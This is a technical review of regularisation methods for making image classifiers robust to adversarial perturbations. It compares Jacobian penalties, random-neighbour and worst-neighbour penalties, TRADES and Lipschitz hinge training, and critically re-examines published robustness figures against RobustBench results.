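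Adding the Hamming penalty to the output penalty doubles clean accuracy, which is surprising because a further constraint would normally make the labels harder to fit. The output penalty may have been weighted too heavily for use on its own, and a smaller weight might have given better accuracy. Without a sweep of the weights, the ablation cannot separate the benefit of the Hamming penalty from the effect of a poorly chosen weight on the output penalty.

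Jin and Rinard also report stability under ℓ2 perturbations and under Wasserstein perturbations, which move brightness between nearby pixels. The penalty samples only ℓ∞ corners, but the stability it produces could carry over to other perturbations because, on average, it measures slope equally in every input direction.

The small network reaches 36.66% clean accuracy and 21.04% verified accuracy, with a limit of 120 seconds per proof. The verified figure can be state of the art, as Jin and Rinard call it, only in a narrow sense, such as among networks of this small design. The RobustBench leaderboard lists a five-layer network from another 2020 paper with 44.73% clean accuracy and 32.24% provable robust accuracy at the same radius. That network's accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is between 32.24% and 32.64%.

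### The first version's claim of 70%

In the first version of their paper, from March 2020, Jin and Rinard claimed 70% robust accuracy against PGD at the same radius. The accompanying code repository, *adversarial regularization* (2020), lists 90.84% clean accuracy for the released network and 71.22% accuracy under 200 steps of PGD with 10 random restarts. These results would have beaten adversarial training on both clean and robust accuracy. Jin and Rinard therefore suggested in their conclusion that encouraging stability along the data manifold leads training to a fundamentally different kind of solution.

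The revised paper reports about 40%, but this figure and the earlier 70% describe two different networks, as their clean accuracies show. The original network classified 90.84% of unperturbed images correctly, and its replacement 69.95%. A stronger attack does not explain the fall, because the revised paper's PGD test used 20 steps instead of 200, with the same step size and number of restarts.

RobustBench lists an independent test of the original network, with the same clean accuracy of 90.84% and a robust accuracy of 1.35% under AutoAttack. The original network was therefore hardly robust, and it scored 71.22% under PGD because that attack failed. This is the most likely reason for the revision, although the figures alone cannot establish why Jin and Rinard retrained the network.

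The original test, with 200 steps and 10 restarts, may have been less thorough than it looked. Croce and Hein found that the loss in a PGD attack with a fixed step size levels off after a few iterations, and they warn that the number of iterations is a misleading measure of an attack's strength. The repository's own figures fit this pattern, since the network kept 72.13% robust accuracy with 20 steps and ten times as many steps lowered that by less than one point.

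Croce and Hein also explain how PGD can fail completely. PGD usually follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The network computes probabilities from exponentials of the scores, so large gaps between scores produce extreme probabilities. If the correct class's score is 110 above every other, each wrong class gets a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁸. This is smaller than the smallest positive number that standard 32-bit arithmetic can store, so it is rounded to zero. The computed gradient is then exactly zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Dividing every score by 10 makes the gradient nonzero again without changing the predicted labels.

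They demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 network from another defence, with 81.30% clean accuracy. Almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and an improved version of PGD that used the cross-entropy loss left robust accuracy at 79.67%. When they replaced that loss with one that does not depend on the scale of the scores, robust accuracy dropped to 41.16%. It is unknown whether the same effect occurred in Jin and Rinard's first network, because RobustBench gives only the combined result of AutoAttack's four attacks, which does not show which attack succeeded or why PGD failed.

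Such failures were common at the time. In Croce and Hein's main evaluation of 49 networks, AutoAttack lowered the published robust accuracy by more than 10 points in 13 cases and by more than 30 points in 8. These results are also a reason for caution about the ablations, for which Jin and Rinard report only PGD results. The network with the Hamming penalty alone has almost the same clean accuracy as the broken first network, and its robust accuracy of 24.87% could also fall substantially under stronger attacks. The 36.90% for both penalties together is more reliable because it comes from AutoAttack+, but it is still Jin and Rinard's own measurement, as RobustBench lists only the first version's network.

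### Comparison with other networks

The revised network looks weaker when compared with networks of similar size than with the adversarial training figures that Jin and Rinard quote. RobustBench includes another PreActResNet-18 from 2020, trained with a method designed to make adversarial training fast. It has 83.34% clean accuracy and 43.21% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, about 13 and 6 points higher than Jin and Rinard's network. Fast adversarial training also weakens the argument from training time, because not every competing method needed 80 GPU hours.

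Later work has widened the gap. A ResNet-18 from 2022 that was adversarially trained without additional images reaches 85.71% clean accuracy and 52.48% accuracy under AutoAttack. The highest robust accuracy on the leaderboard for a network of any size trained without extra or synthetic images is 58.09%.

In April 2026, the top entry on RobustBench had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. It is a much larger network, trained on 300 million synthetic images in addition to the original data. Another network has a higher accuracy under AutoAttack, 75.28%, but ranks second because a stronger attack lowers its accuracy to 73.10%. It is a copy of the top network with an added operation that suppresses small variations in its internal values. That operation interferes with the gradients AutoAttack uses, and the stronger attack avoids this problem by substituting an approximate gradient.

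## Other penalties on local output change

Several other penalties limit how much a network's output changes near its training points. Derivative penalties use the slope of the output at the training point. Random-neighbour penalties compare outputs at randomly perturbed copies of the point, as Jin and Rinard do with corner pairs. Worst-neighbour penalties require a search for the perturbation that changes the output most, which usually takes more computation.

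### Penalising the Jacobian

Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, penalise the derivatives directly. Their loss for one example is

V(f(x), y) + (γ/2) · ‖J(x)‖²,

where V is the fitting loss, γ is the penalty weight and ‖J‖ is the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian.

Computing this norm exactly takes one backward pass for each of the C class scores. That means ten passes for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Hoffman and colleagues instead draw a random vector v of length 1, with one entry per class, and compute the gradient of the single number v · f(x). One backward pass then gives vJ, a random combination of the rows of J, and

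‖J‖² = C · (the average of ‖vJ‖² over all directions of v).

For the earlier matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), v = (1, 1)/√2 gives an estimate of 2 × 37 = 74, and v = (1, −1)/√2 gives 2 × 13 = 26. Their average is 50, the exact value. One formula in the paper omits the factor C, but the algorithm includes it.

Hoffman and colleagues prove that the variance of a single estimate is at most 2(C − 1)/(C + 2) times the square of the true value, so with ten classes the standard deviation can reach 122% of the true value. Averaging over a batch of 100 images brings this down to about 12%. In their tests, one projection per image gave almost the same accuracy and Jacobian norm as the exact calculation. Training took about 1.3 times as long as ordinary training for a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and about twice as long for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori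 (2017) had already used the same estimator in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models*. With 2,000 MNIST training images, their networks were no less accurate than those trained with the full Jacobian.

With γ = 0.01, the penalty greatly reduced the Jacobian norm and changed clean accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points. On MNIST, the average norm on test images fell from 32.9 to 1.1, while clean accuracy rose from 98.9% to 99.0%. On CIFAR-10, the norm of a small convolutional network fell from 115.1 to 4.0 and its clean accuracy from 76.8% to 75.4%. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, gave the highest clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 (80.7%) and also the largest norm (184.2).

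Hoffman and colleagues plot accuracy under attack against perturbation size, but do not give figures at a standard radius. On MNIST, the Jacobian penalty outperformed adversarial training under PGD and under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The adversarial training was a weak baseline because it used only one-step perturbations of at most 0.01 per pixel, while the PGD test allowed up to 32/255, or about 0.125. On CIFAR-10, the penalty again helped against the Carlini-Wagner attack, but combining it with adversarial training gave mixed results under PGD.

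They also report that raising γ could typically double the distance to a successful attack without much loss of clean accuracy. That gain is modest compared with a 29-fold fall in the Jacobian norm, although the two figures come from networks with different additional regularisers. Part of the fall in the norm may reflect smaller scores, which do not make the labels more stable.

### Which derivatives to penalise

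An older method, double backpropagation, penalises the gradient of the fitting loss instead of the gradients of the scores. Hoffman and colleagues trace it to Drucker and LeCun in 1991. It needs only one gradient per example, but that gradient can be small when the Jacobian is large. For cross-entropy, the gradient is a weighted sum of the rows of J. Each row's weight is the predicted probability of its class, with 1 subtracted for the correct class. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.999, no weight exceeds 0.001 in magnitude, so the penalty can be tiny even when the scores are steep. Varga and colleagues found that penalising the Jacobian of the scores worked somewhat better than penalising that of the probabilities, perhaps because a confident network's probabilities also barely change.

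Averaging the outputs before taking the gradient causes a similar problem. *ROAD* (2026), a method for training image generators, uses a second network that gives each image many scores. If one score rises as fast as another falls, their average is flat and a penalty on the average's gradient is zero. *ROAD* therefore penalises the full Jacobian, which it also estimates with random projections.

Before the projection method, Gu and Rigazio had penalised each layer's Jacobian separately to save computation. According to Hoffman and colleagues, this restricts the network more than necessary. Suppose one layer multiplies its two inputs by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Together the layers leave the input unchanged, so the full Jacobian has a squared norm of 2, but the squared norms of the separate layers add up to about 200. *DREG* (2026) also penalises each layer separately,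 but scales the penalty by the slope of each unit's activation function, so weights into a unit add little to the penalty when that slope is close to zero.

The choice of matrix norm also affects results. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) penalises the length of the Jacobian's longest row, which is the most that any single score can change per unit of ℓ2 input change. For the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), this is √41 ≈ 6.4, compared with a Frobenius norm of 7.07. The paper reports better results than with Frobenius, spectral or ℓ∞ penalties, even when the penalty was updated only once every several training steps.

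### Random neighbours estimate the same norm

Over a small enough radius, a random-neighbour penalty is a noisy estimate of the Jacobian penalty. If the slope is constant between the two copies in Jin and Rinard's corner pairs, the squared output difference averages 4ε²‖J‖² for any Jacobian, as it did in the earlier two-by-two example. The squared change in output i is 4(Σⱼ Jᵢⱼρⱼ)², where every ρⱼ is +ε or −ε. Expanding the square gives terms Jᵢⱼ²ε² and cross terms containing ρⱼρₖ, which average to zero because the signs are independent.

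Jin and Rinard's output penalty with weight a therefore matches a Jacobian penalty with γ = 8aε². Their final settings, a = 8 and ε = 8/255, give γ ≈ 0.063. Hoffman and colleagues scale CIFAR-10 pixel values from −1 to 1, which halves the derivatives, so their γ of 0.01 is equivalent to 0.0025 on a scale from 0 to 1. On that scale, Jin and Rinard's penalty is about 25 times stronger. This could be one reason their network loses more clean accuracy, though the architectures differ and the Hamming penalty also contributes.

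A similar result holds for a Gaussian neighbour x + u, where every entry of u is an independent draw from the same normal distribution. The stretch ratio is ‖Ju‖/‖u‖, which depends only on the direction of u. All directions are equally likely, and the squared entries of a vector of length 1 add up to 1, so each of the d squared entries averages 1/d. The cross terms again average to zero. This gives

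average squared stretch ratio = ‖J‖²/d.

*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) uses a version without the division, in which the entries of u have variance 1 and the average of ‖Ju‖² equals ‖J‖². It computes Ju by forward-mode differentiation, which needs a forward pass but no backward pass to the input.

Typical stretch ratios are much smaller than the stability constant. At a CIFAR-10 image where the Jacobian norm is 4.0, the root-mean-square stretch ratio for very close random neighbours is 4.0/√3,072 ≈ 0.07. J has only ten rows, so at most ten perpendicular input directions account for all of its squared norm, and the stretch in the steepest direction is at least 4.0/√10 ≈ 1.26. For any network with 3,072 inputs and ten outputs, the stretch in the steepest direction at a point is therefore at least √307.2 ≈ 17.5 times the root-mean-square ratio.

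### Why an attack can succeed when the penalty is small

The gap can be wider for ℓ∞ perturbations. If the margin is a linear function of 3,072 pixel values with equal weights, the worst corner of the ℓ∞ ball changes it √3,072 ≈ 55 times as much as a typical random corner, which is the largest ratio possible for a linear function of that many inputs.

With weights of 0.1 and ε = 8/255, the output typically changes by 0.17 and at worst by 9.6. If the margin is 3, an attacker can change the label with less than a third of the allowed radius. An attack that follows the gradient finds such a perturbation in one step, but random sampling will never find one in practice, because a random corner changes the label with probability below 10⁻⁶⁴.

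A network can also reduce the penalty without becoming more stable against ℓ∞ attacks. A score equal to the value of one pixel and a score equal to the average of all 3,072 have the same worst ℓ∞ change, because raising every pixel by ε raises both scores by ε. But the squared gradient norm is 1 for the single pixel and 1/3,072 for the average, so switching to the average cuts the penalty by a factor of 3,072. The switch does help against ℓ2 attacks, because the worst ℓ2 change is ε times the gradient norm.

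The same gap may explain a result that puzzled Hoffman and colleagues. On ImageNet, their penalty made a network more resistant to attacks but did not visibly improve its resistance to random noise, even though the penalty measures sensitivity to random directions. They suggest that the network already withstood such noise without the penalty, which is plausible because random noise has so little effect on the scores.

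### Searching for the worst neighbour

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, penalise the change at a neighbour chosen to make that change as large as possible:

V(f(x), y) + γ · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + r)).

Here p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities, and r is the perturbation of ℓ2 length at most ε that maximises the KL divergence. This divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ more. The penalty uses the network's own current predictions in place of labels, so it also works on unlabelled images.

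The gradient of the divergence cannot show which way to move from x, because the divergence is at its minimum there and the gradient is zero. Miyato and colleagues use the second derivatives instead. Near x, the divergence is about ½rᵀHr, where H is the matrix of second derivatives, and the worst r points along the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue. They approximate that direction by power iteration:

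1. Draw a random direction d of length 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the divergence at x + ξd, with ξ = 10⁻⁶. This is approximately ξHd, so H itself is never needed.
3. Rescale the result to length 1 and use it as the new d. Repeat steps 2 and 3 K times in all.
4. Set r = εd and compute the penalty there.

For example, if H has eigenvalues 9 and 1 and d starts halfway between their eigenvectors, dᵀHd is 5. After one iteration it is 8.9, close to the maximum of 9.

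One iteration was enough in their experiments, which surprised them. This is probably because H is built from the Jacobian and, with ten classes, has at most nine nonzero eigenvalues. Most of a random direction in 3,072 dimensions has no effect on the probabilities, and one multiplication by H removes that part.

Miyato and colleagues also trained networks with K = 0, which leaves the direction random. To second order, this penalises the average eigenvalue of H instead of the largest. On CIFAR-10 with all 50,000 labels, the test error was 6.67% without either penalty, 6.30% with random directions and 5.81% with virtual adversarial training. With 4,000 labels and the other images unlabelled, it was 18.56% with random directions and 14.87% with virtual adversarial training. These errors were measured on unperturbed images, so they show better generalisation but don't measure robustness.

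TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues designed for robustness, has the same form of loss, but the neighbour x′ can be anywhere in the ℓ∞ ball around x. The search for x′ starts from x plus a little Gaussian noise, because the gradient is zero at x itself, and then takes K steps of PGD to increase the divergence between p(x) and p(x′). For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues use ten steps of size 0.007 and a radius of 0.031.

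Zhang and colleagues' argument for searching for the worst neighbour starts with two classes and a single score f, whose sign gives the label. If the label can change within the radius, then f(x) · f(x′) is zero or negative for some x′ in that radius. A penalty such as max(0, 1 − f(x)f(x′)) is at least 1 whenever this product is zero or negative, so its largest value within the radius is at least 1 for every input whose label can change. The average of these largest values over all inputs is therefore an upper bound on the boundary error. An average over random neighbours gives no such bound. Even with a search, the bound may not hold in practice, because PGD can miss the worst neighbour. They describe their extension to more than two classes as a heuristic.

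The methods differ considerably in cost. The table counts passes per training example and includes the fitting loss.

| Penalty | Forward | Backward | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | |
| Exact Jacobian | 1 | C to the input, then one through those gradients | Changes away from x |
| Jacobian with one projection | 1 | 1 to the input, then one through that gradient | Changes away from x |
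| Corner pair | 3 | 3 | Rare directions; equal rises on both sides of x |
| Virtual adversarial training, K = 1 | 3 | 3 | Directions that become harmful only farther from x |
| TRADES, K = 10 | 12 | 12 | Neighbours that PGD fails to find |

### How the penalties compare under attack

Zhang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with earlier penalties and compared them with TRADES under 20 steps of PGD at radius 0.031.

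| Penalty | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian neighbours | 94.64% | 0.15% |
| Gradient of the loss | 95.34% | 0% |
| TRADES, weight 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% |

The contrast is large, but the earlier penalties may have been too weak to have much effect. An ordinarily trained network of the same design has 95.29% clean accuracy, so the gradient penalty did not reduce accuracy. A random-neighbour penalty with a large weight can give some robustness, as Jin and Rinard's output penalty did on its own, but it greatly lowers clean accuracy.

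Researchers also disagree about how well gradient penalties work. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) claims that its version can compete with multi-step adversarial training, though it acknowledges that earlier versions could not. Its method estimates the gradient term from finite differences, which avoids double backpropagation, and training on ImageNet took 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) nevertheless states that no previous work had shown competitive results on ImageNet with such penalties. The main evaluations in the 2024 paper use AutoAttack, a test that did not exist in 2019. The paper reports much stronger gains on ImageNet from training the gradients to line up with the edges in each image.

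TRADES is still a common baseline. *SORA* (2026) runs it with ten search steps and a weight of 6. *Generalist++* (2025), which also tests with AutoAttack, uses a weight of 1.

### The TRADES weight sweep

The choice of weight matters because it sets the balance between clean and robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues measured this by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs at each of ten weights, with the same search settings throughout. They then attacked each network with 20 PGD steps of size 0.003. Six of the ten weights show the pattern:

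| Penalty weight | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As the weight rises, each further point of robustness requires giving up more clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 increases accuracy under PGD by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by 4.3. Going from 1 to 5 adds only another 6 points under PGD and lowers clean accuracy by 5.3. The last step, from 4 to 5, lowers clean accuracy by 1.2 points and adds 0.4 under PGD, a gain about the size of the variation that Zhang and colleagues report at a single weight.

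On MNIST, with a radius of 0.1, the same increase from 0.1 to 5 raised accuracy under PGD from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered clean accuracy from 99.41% to 99.16%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the drop in clean accuracy is smaller because the task is easier.

These 2019 results come from PGD attacks alone. For the larger TRADES network with weight 6, increasing the attack from 20 to 1,000 steps lowered accuracy only from 56.61% to 56.43%, but adding steps is a weak check, as the first version of Jin and Rinard's network showed. The adversarially trained ResNet-18 from 2022 described earlier is more accurate under AutoAttack than any network in the sweep was under PGD.

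### Where curvature breaks the first-order link

The link between random neighbours and the Jacobian holds only if the slope stays nearly constant across the radius. For example, suppose f(x) = x + 50x², with x = 0 and a radius of 0.03. The slope at 0 is 1. The outputs at 0.03 and −0.03 are 0.075 and 0.015, so the symmetric pair has a stretch ratio of 0.06/0.06 = 1, the same as the slope. But the output changes by 0.075 between 0 and 0.03, so the true stability constant is 0.075/0.03 = 2.5. Neither the Jacobian penalty nor the symmetric pair captures the curvature, but comparing x with a single neighbour can detect it.

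In this example, the linear part of the change grows in proportion to the distance, and the curved part grows with the square of the distance. At a distance of 0.001, the linear part is 0.001 and the curved part is 0.00005, so the slope gives a good estimate. At 0.02, both parts are 0.02, so the slope accounts for only half of the change. In a ReLU network, the slope instead changes abruptly where units switch on or off, and Jin and Rinard's Hamming penalty addresses this problem.

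Curvature also limits how much computation can be saved by shortening the search for the worst neighbour. A one-step search predicts the worst neighbour from the gradient at its starting point, and the prediction may be wrong at a large radius. Training can then end in catastrophic overfitting, in which a network resists one-step attacks but loses almost all its robustness to multi-step ones. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cut the TRADES search to one step on CIFAR-10 and found that catastrophic overfitting still occurred at larger perturbation sizes.

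One of its one-step versions, with a perturbation radius of 16/255 and a weight of 6, had 91.50% clean accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' sweep, ten-step training with about half that radius and a weight of 5 lowered clean accuracy to 81.72%. The larger radius and weight should have lowered accuracy more, so the single step was probably failing to find the harmful perturbations.

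## Setting the constant through the target, the weight and the sampling radius

The penalties described so far push every local change in output towards zero. A hinge penalty instead ignores a pair of inputs until its stretch ratio (output distance divided by input distance) exceeds a chosen limit. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen use such a penalty in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*. For each training image xᵢ, they draw one neighbour yᵢ by adding Gaussian noise to every input value, and they add this term to the fitting loss:

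λ · Σᵢ max(0, ‖φ(xᵢ) − φ(yᵢ)‖² − L²‖xᵢ − yᵢ‖²).

Here φ is the embedding network, which turns an image into a list of 16 or 64 numbers that a final layer classifies. Both distances are ℓ2.

The target constant L is the largest stretch that training does not penalise, and the penalty weight λ sets how strongly it penalises any excess. The standard deviation σ of the noise sets the sampling radius, which is the distance from an image to its neighbours. With d input values, this distance is about σ√d. For CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.03, it is 0.03 × √3,072 ≈ 1.66 and varies by only about 1% from draw to draw.

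With L = 0.032, two such inputs may be up to 0.032 × 1.66 ≈ 0.053 apart in the embedding. If they are 0.04 apart, the penalty and its gradient are zero, so it has no effect on training. If they are 0.13 apart, the stretch ratio is 0.078 and the excess is 0.13² − 0.053² ≈ 0.014. With λ = 10, the pair adds 0.14 to the loss.

The penalty on one pair is λ‖x − y‖² · max(0, s² − L²), where s is the stretch ratio. If the network's slope is constant over the distances involved, doubling the sampling radius σ therefore has the same effect as quadrupling the weight λ.

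Hinge penalties with a target constant appeared earlier in work on generative adversarial networks, which train an image generator against a second network called the critic. One common version requires the critic's stability constant to be at most 1. Terjék (2019), in *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization*, reports that a hinge on sampled pairs had worked only on toy problems and did considerably worse on CIFAR-10. He suggested that random pairs fall far short of the largest violation. His method instead uses power iteration to search for a neighbour with a large violation, as virtual adversarial training does, and with that change the hinge worked on CIFAR-10. He measured success by the quality of the generated images, so the result is only weak evidence about robustness. Khan and colleagues kept the random neighbours, which need only one extra pass through the embedding network per batch.

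### The experiments

Khan and colleagues used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, which has 9,469 training photographs from ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. They shrank these photographs to 64 by 64 pixels. They trained small networks for 50 epochs each, with two convolutional layers for MNIST and three for the other datasets. They used five-fold cross-validation, training on four fifths of each training set, testing on the remaining fifth, and averaging the results over the five possible splits.

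They trained each embedding network together with a linear final layer, with or without the penalty, and then froze the embedding network. They then fitted two other classifiers, or heads, to its embedding, a linear SVM and generalised learning vector quantisation (GLVQ). GLVQ learns one example image per class, called a prototype, and gives each input the class of the nearest prototype in the embedding. Using the same embedding for all three heads separates the effect of the penalty from the effect of the head.

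A short theorem motivates penalising the embedding. If φ has stability constant L around x, and the head gives the same label to every point within r of φ(x), then the whole classifier gives the same label to every input within r/L of x. An input change of at most r/L moves the embedding by at most r, which is too little to change the label.

### What the weight changes

The violation rate is the share of sampled pairs whose stretch ratio exceeds L. Khan and colleagues measured it at the end of training for six values of the weight. They fixed L at 0.032 and set σ to 0.1 for MNIST and 0.03 for the other two datasets.

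| λ | MNIST clean | MNIST violations | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 violations | Imagenette clean | Imagenette violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.47% | 0.867 | 78.12% | 1.000 | 76.36% | 0.983 |
| 5 | 98.33% | 0.410 | 77.17% | 0.988 | 72.31% | 0.770 |
| 10 | 98.32% | 0.252 | 75.54% | 0.952 | 66.49% | 0.551 |
| 20 | 98.13% | 0.147 | 73.56% | 0.839 | 56.11% | 0.334 |
| 50 | 98.21% | 0.070 | 70.17% | 0.590 | 40.09% | 0.189 |
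| 100 | 98.08% | 0.041 | 67.00% | 0.401 | 30.69% | 0.131 |

A larger weight λ lowers the violation rate on every dataset, but the loss in clean accuracy differs greatly between datasets. Between λ = 1 and λ = 100, the MNIST network loses only 0.4 points, while the CIFAR-10 network loses 11 and the Imagenette network loses 46.

On CIFAR-10, the same proportional cut in the mean stretch ratio also lowers clean accuracy more at larger λ. Raising λ from 1 to 10 cuts the ratio by about 60%, from 0.200 to 0.081, and lowers accuracy by 2.6 points. Raising it from 10 to 100 cuts the ratio by about 60% again, to 0.034, but lowers accuracy by 8.5 points.

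A low violation rate is not worth pursuing for its own sake. The Imagenette network with λ = 100 keeps 87% of its pairs within the limit but misclassifies more than two thirds of the images.

Khan and colleagues chose λ = 10 for their main experiments. Their sweep over λ shows how much clean accuracy falls as the weight increases, but they do not report accuracy under attack at the other weights, so the sweep does not show how much robustness a larger weight adds.

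### Why the attained stretch misses the target

At λ = 10, the mean stretch ratio on CIFAR-10 is 0.081, about 2.5 times the target. The method does not force the network to reach the target. The fitting loss favours moving the classes apart in the embedding, which tends to increase the stretch, and training settles where reducing the penalty further would raise the fitting loss by as much.

This competition is visible during training on MNIST, where the weighted penalty rises for the first five to ten epochs, while the network spreads out an initially compressed embedding, and then declines. MNIST digits are easy to separate, so the network can fit them and still meet the target on most pairs, with a mean stretch of 0.028. On CIFAR-10, even λ = 100 reduces the mean stretch only to 0.034.

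### When the target matters

Khan and colleagues also tried nine values of L between 0 and 1. At L = 0.707 and above, the penalty was close to zero, often below 10⁻⁴. Ordinary training already keeps the stretch of random pairs below these values of L, so the hinge was almost always zero and gave the network almost no gradient. They did not test whether the resulting networks differed from unpenalised ones, but there is little reason to expect a difference.

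The loss curves for L = 0.032 and L = 0 nearly coincided on all three datasets, and lowering L below 0.032 did not improve robustness further. This is mostly because, for a pair over the limit, L only affects the subtracted term L²‖x − y‖². That term does not depend on the network's parameters, so the gradient is the same for every L that the pair exceeds. On CIFAR-10 with λ = 10, 95% of pairs are already over the limit at L = 0.032, so lowering L to 0 adds only the remaining 5%.

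On MNIST, lowering L to 0 adds about 75% of the pairs, but these pairs have little influence. They are at most 0.032 × 2.8 ≈ 0.09 apart in the embedding, and the gradient of a squared distance shrinks with the distance.

Even at L = 0, where only a constant embedding would bring the penalty to zero, the networks did not collapse.

At the chosen setting of L = 0.032, the hinge therefore has little effect on CIFAR-10. The regulariser acts almost like a plain random-neighbour penalty, and its strength depends almost entirely on λ. L would have more influence at intermediate values, where some pairs stay over the limit during training and many others go unpenalised. Khan and colleagues tested targets in this range, from 0.071 to 0.316, but they report only loss curves for them, not accuracy under attack.

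The choice of L also casts doubt on the results of the conference version, *Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training* (Khalid and Paaßen, 2026; Khan appears there as Khalid). It used L = 1 with a weight of 10 and the same noise levels, and reported that GLVQ with the penalty consistently withstood one-step attacks better than the alternatives. In the longer paper, Khan and colleagues find that the penalty is almost inactive at L = 1. They also disclose a mistake in preliminary experiments with L = 1, in which the attack worked on a loss that included the penalty. They do not say that these were the conference experiments, but a penalty that is nearly always zero can hardly have produced the reported gains.

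The two papers also define L differently. The conference version puts squared distances into a hinge of the form D − L·d, so its L corresponds to L² in the longer paper. The two definitions agree at L = 1, but 0.001 in the conference version corresponds to about 0.032 in the longer paper. This probably explains why the tested values include 0.071, 0.224 and 0.707, which are the square roots of 0.005, 0.05 and 0.5.

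### From sampled stretch to the stability constant

A mean stretch of 0.081 corresponds to a much larger Jacobian norm, because sampling random neighbours averages the stretch over thousands of directions. To first order, for Gaussian neighbours, the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian is about √d times the typical stretch ratio, where d is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10 this gives 0.081 × √3,072 ≈ 4.5.

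As with the ten class scores earlier, dividing the norm by the square root of the number of rows gives a lower bound on the steepest stretch. The embedding has 64 rows here, so the bound is 4.5/√64 ≈ 0.56. The same calculation works for the other datasets, with 16 rows for MNIST.

| Dataset (λ = 10) | Input values | Mean stretch | Jacobian norm | Steepest stretch, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
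| MNIST | 784 | 0.028 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.081 | 4.5 | 0.56 |
| Imagenette | 12,288 | 0.041 | 4.5 | 0.57 |

On MNIST, the mean stretch is below the target of 0.032, but the average stability constant is at least six times the target. On CIFAR-10, the average constant is at least 17 times the target. These figures assume that the slope is roughly constant between an image and its neighbour, and they measure distance in the units of the network's input. The CIFAR-10 images are divided by a standard deviation of about 0.25 before they enter the network, so if the noise is added after that step, the norm per unit of pixel value is about four times larger.

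The gap changes the radius that the theorem guarantees. Suppose the head gives the same label to everything within 0.1 of φ(x). If the true constant is 0.032, the label is stable for every input change shorter than 0.1/0.032 ≈ 3.1. If it is 0.56, the guaranteed radius is only about 0.18. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their radius is not certified, because the mean stretch is only a lower bound on the constant. Elsewhere they infer from the penalty being inactive at L = 0.707 that ordinary training never stretches distances by more than that factor, but this inference holds only for the random directions they sampled.

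The table also shows that a fixed L is less strict on datasets with larger inputs. A mean stretch of 0.032 corresponds to a Jacobian norm of 0.9 on MNIST, 1.8 on CIFAR-10 and 3.5 on Imagenette. When an input has more values, the difference between two randomly sampled points lies less along the network's steep directions, so a steeper network can meet the same target.

An upper bound on the local constant requires a proof instead of samples, and calculating one can reveal a steep direction that every sampled neighbour missed. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computes certified upper bounds for two MNIST networks, one trained conventionally and one for robustness, over regions of several sizes. The bounds agreed with how often attacks at the same scale succeeded.

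### Smaller distances without more stable labels

A smaller stretch helps only if the margin does not shrink with it. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, give the radius that a stability constant certifies for a correctly classified input as

margin / (√2 · L),

where L bounds the ℓ2 change of the whole list of scores. The factor √2 appears because the difference between two scores can change by at most √2 times the change in the list. Dividing every score by the same number lowers L but leaves this radius unchanged.

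A network can also reduce the penalty on the embedding without becoming more robust. If it divides its embedding by 10 and multiplies the weights of the linear layer above by 10, the scores, labels and robustness stay the same, but every squared distance in the embedding falls by a factor of 100. Khan and colleagues applied a general penalty on squared weights (weight decay of 10⁻⁴), which discourages large weights only weakly. GLVQ doesn't need a compensating layer, because the nearest prototype remains the nearest when all distances shrink by the same factor.

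They partly recognise the problem, noting that the prototype margin and L shrink together, so the guaranteed radius does not grow simply as 1/L. *Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants* (2023) describes a related fault in training losses with a fixed margin, which does not adjust as the outputs shrink. Rescaling cannot fully explain the CIFAR-10 results, because clean accuracy fell, and it would not have fallen if the network could satisfy the penalty by rescaling alone. But rescaling may be one reason why a large fall in stretch improved robustness so little there.

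### Accuracy under attack

The penalty clearly improves robustness on MNIST. With it, GLVQ keeps about 81% accuracy under the one-step attack at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.20, and about 53% under PGD at the same radius, where every unpenalised model is close to zero. The Carlini-Wagner attack needs a mean ℓ2 change of 2.93 to alter GLVQ's predicted label, compared with 1.57 without the penalty. For the linear and SVM heads, the penalty raises the change needed from 0.91 to 1.79.

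On the colour images the gains are smaller and depend on the attack. For the Carlini-Wagner attack, the mean change needed to alter a GLVQ label is 0.194 on CIFAR-10 with or without the penalty. On Imagenette it rises from 0.387 to 0.414 with the penalty, but the attack's results vary more than that between runs, with the figure for the unpenalised linear model moving from 0.36 to 0.46.

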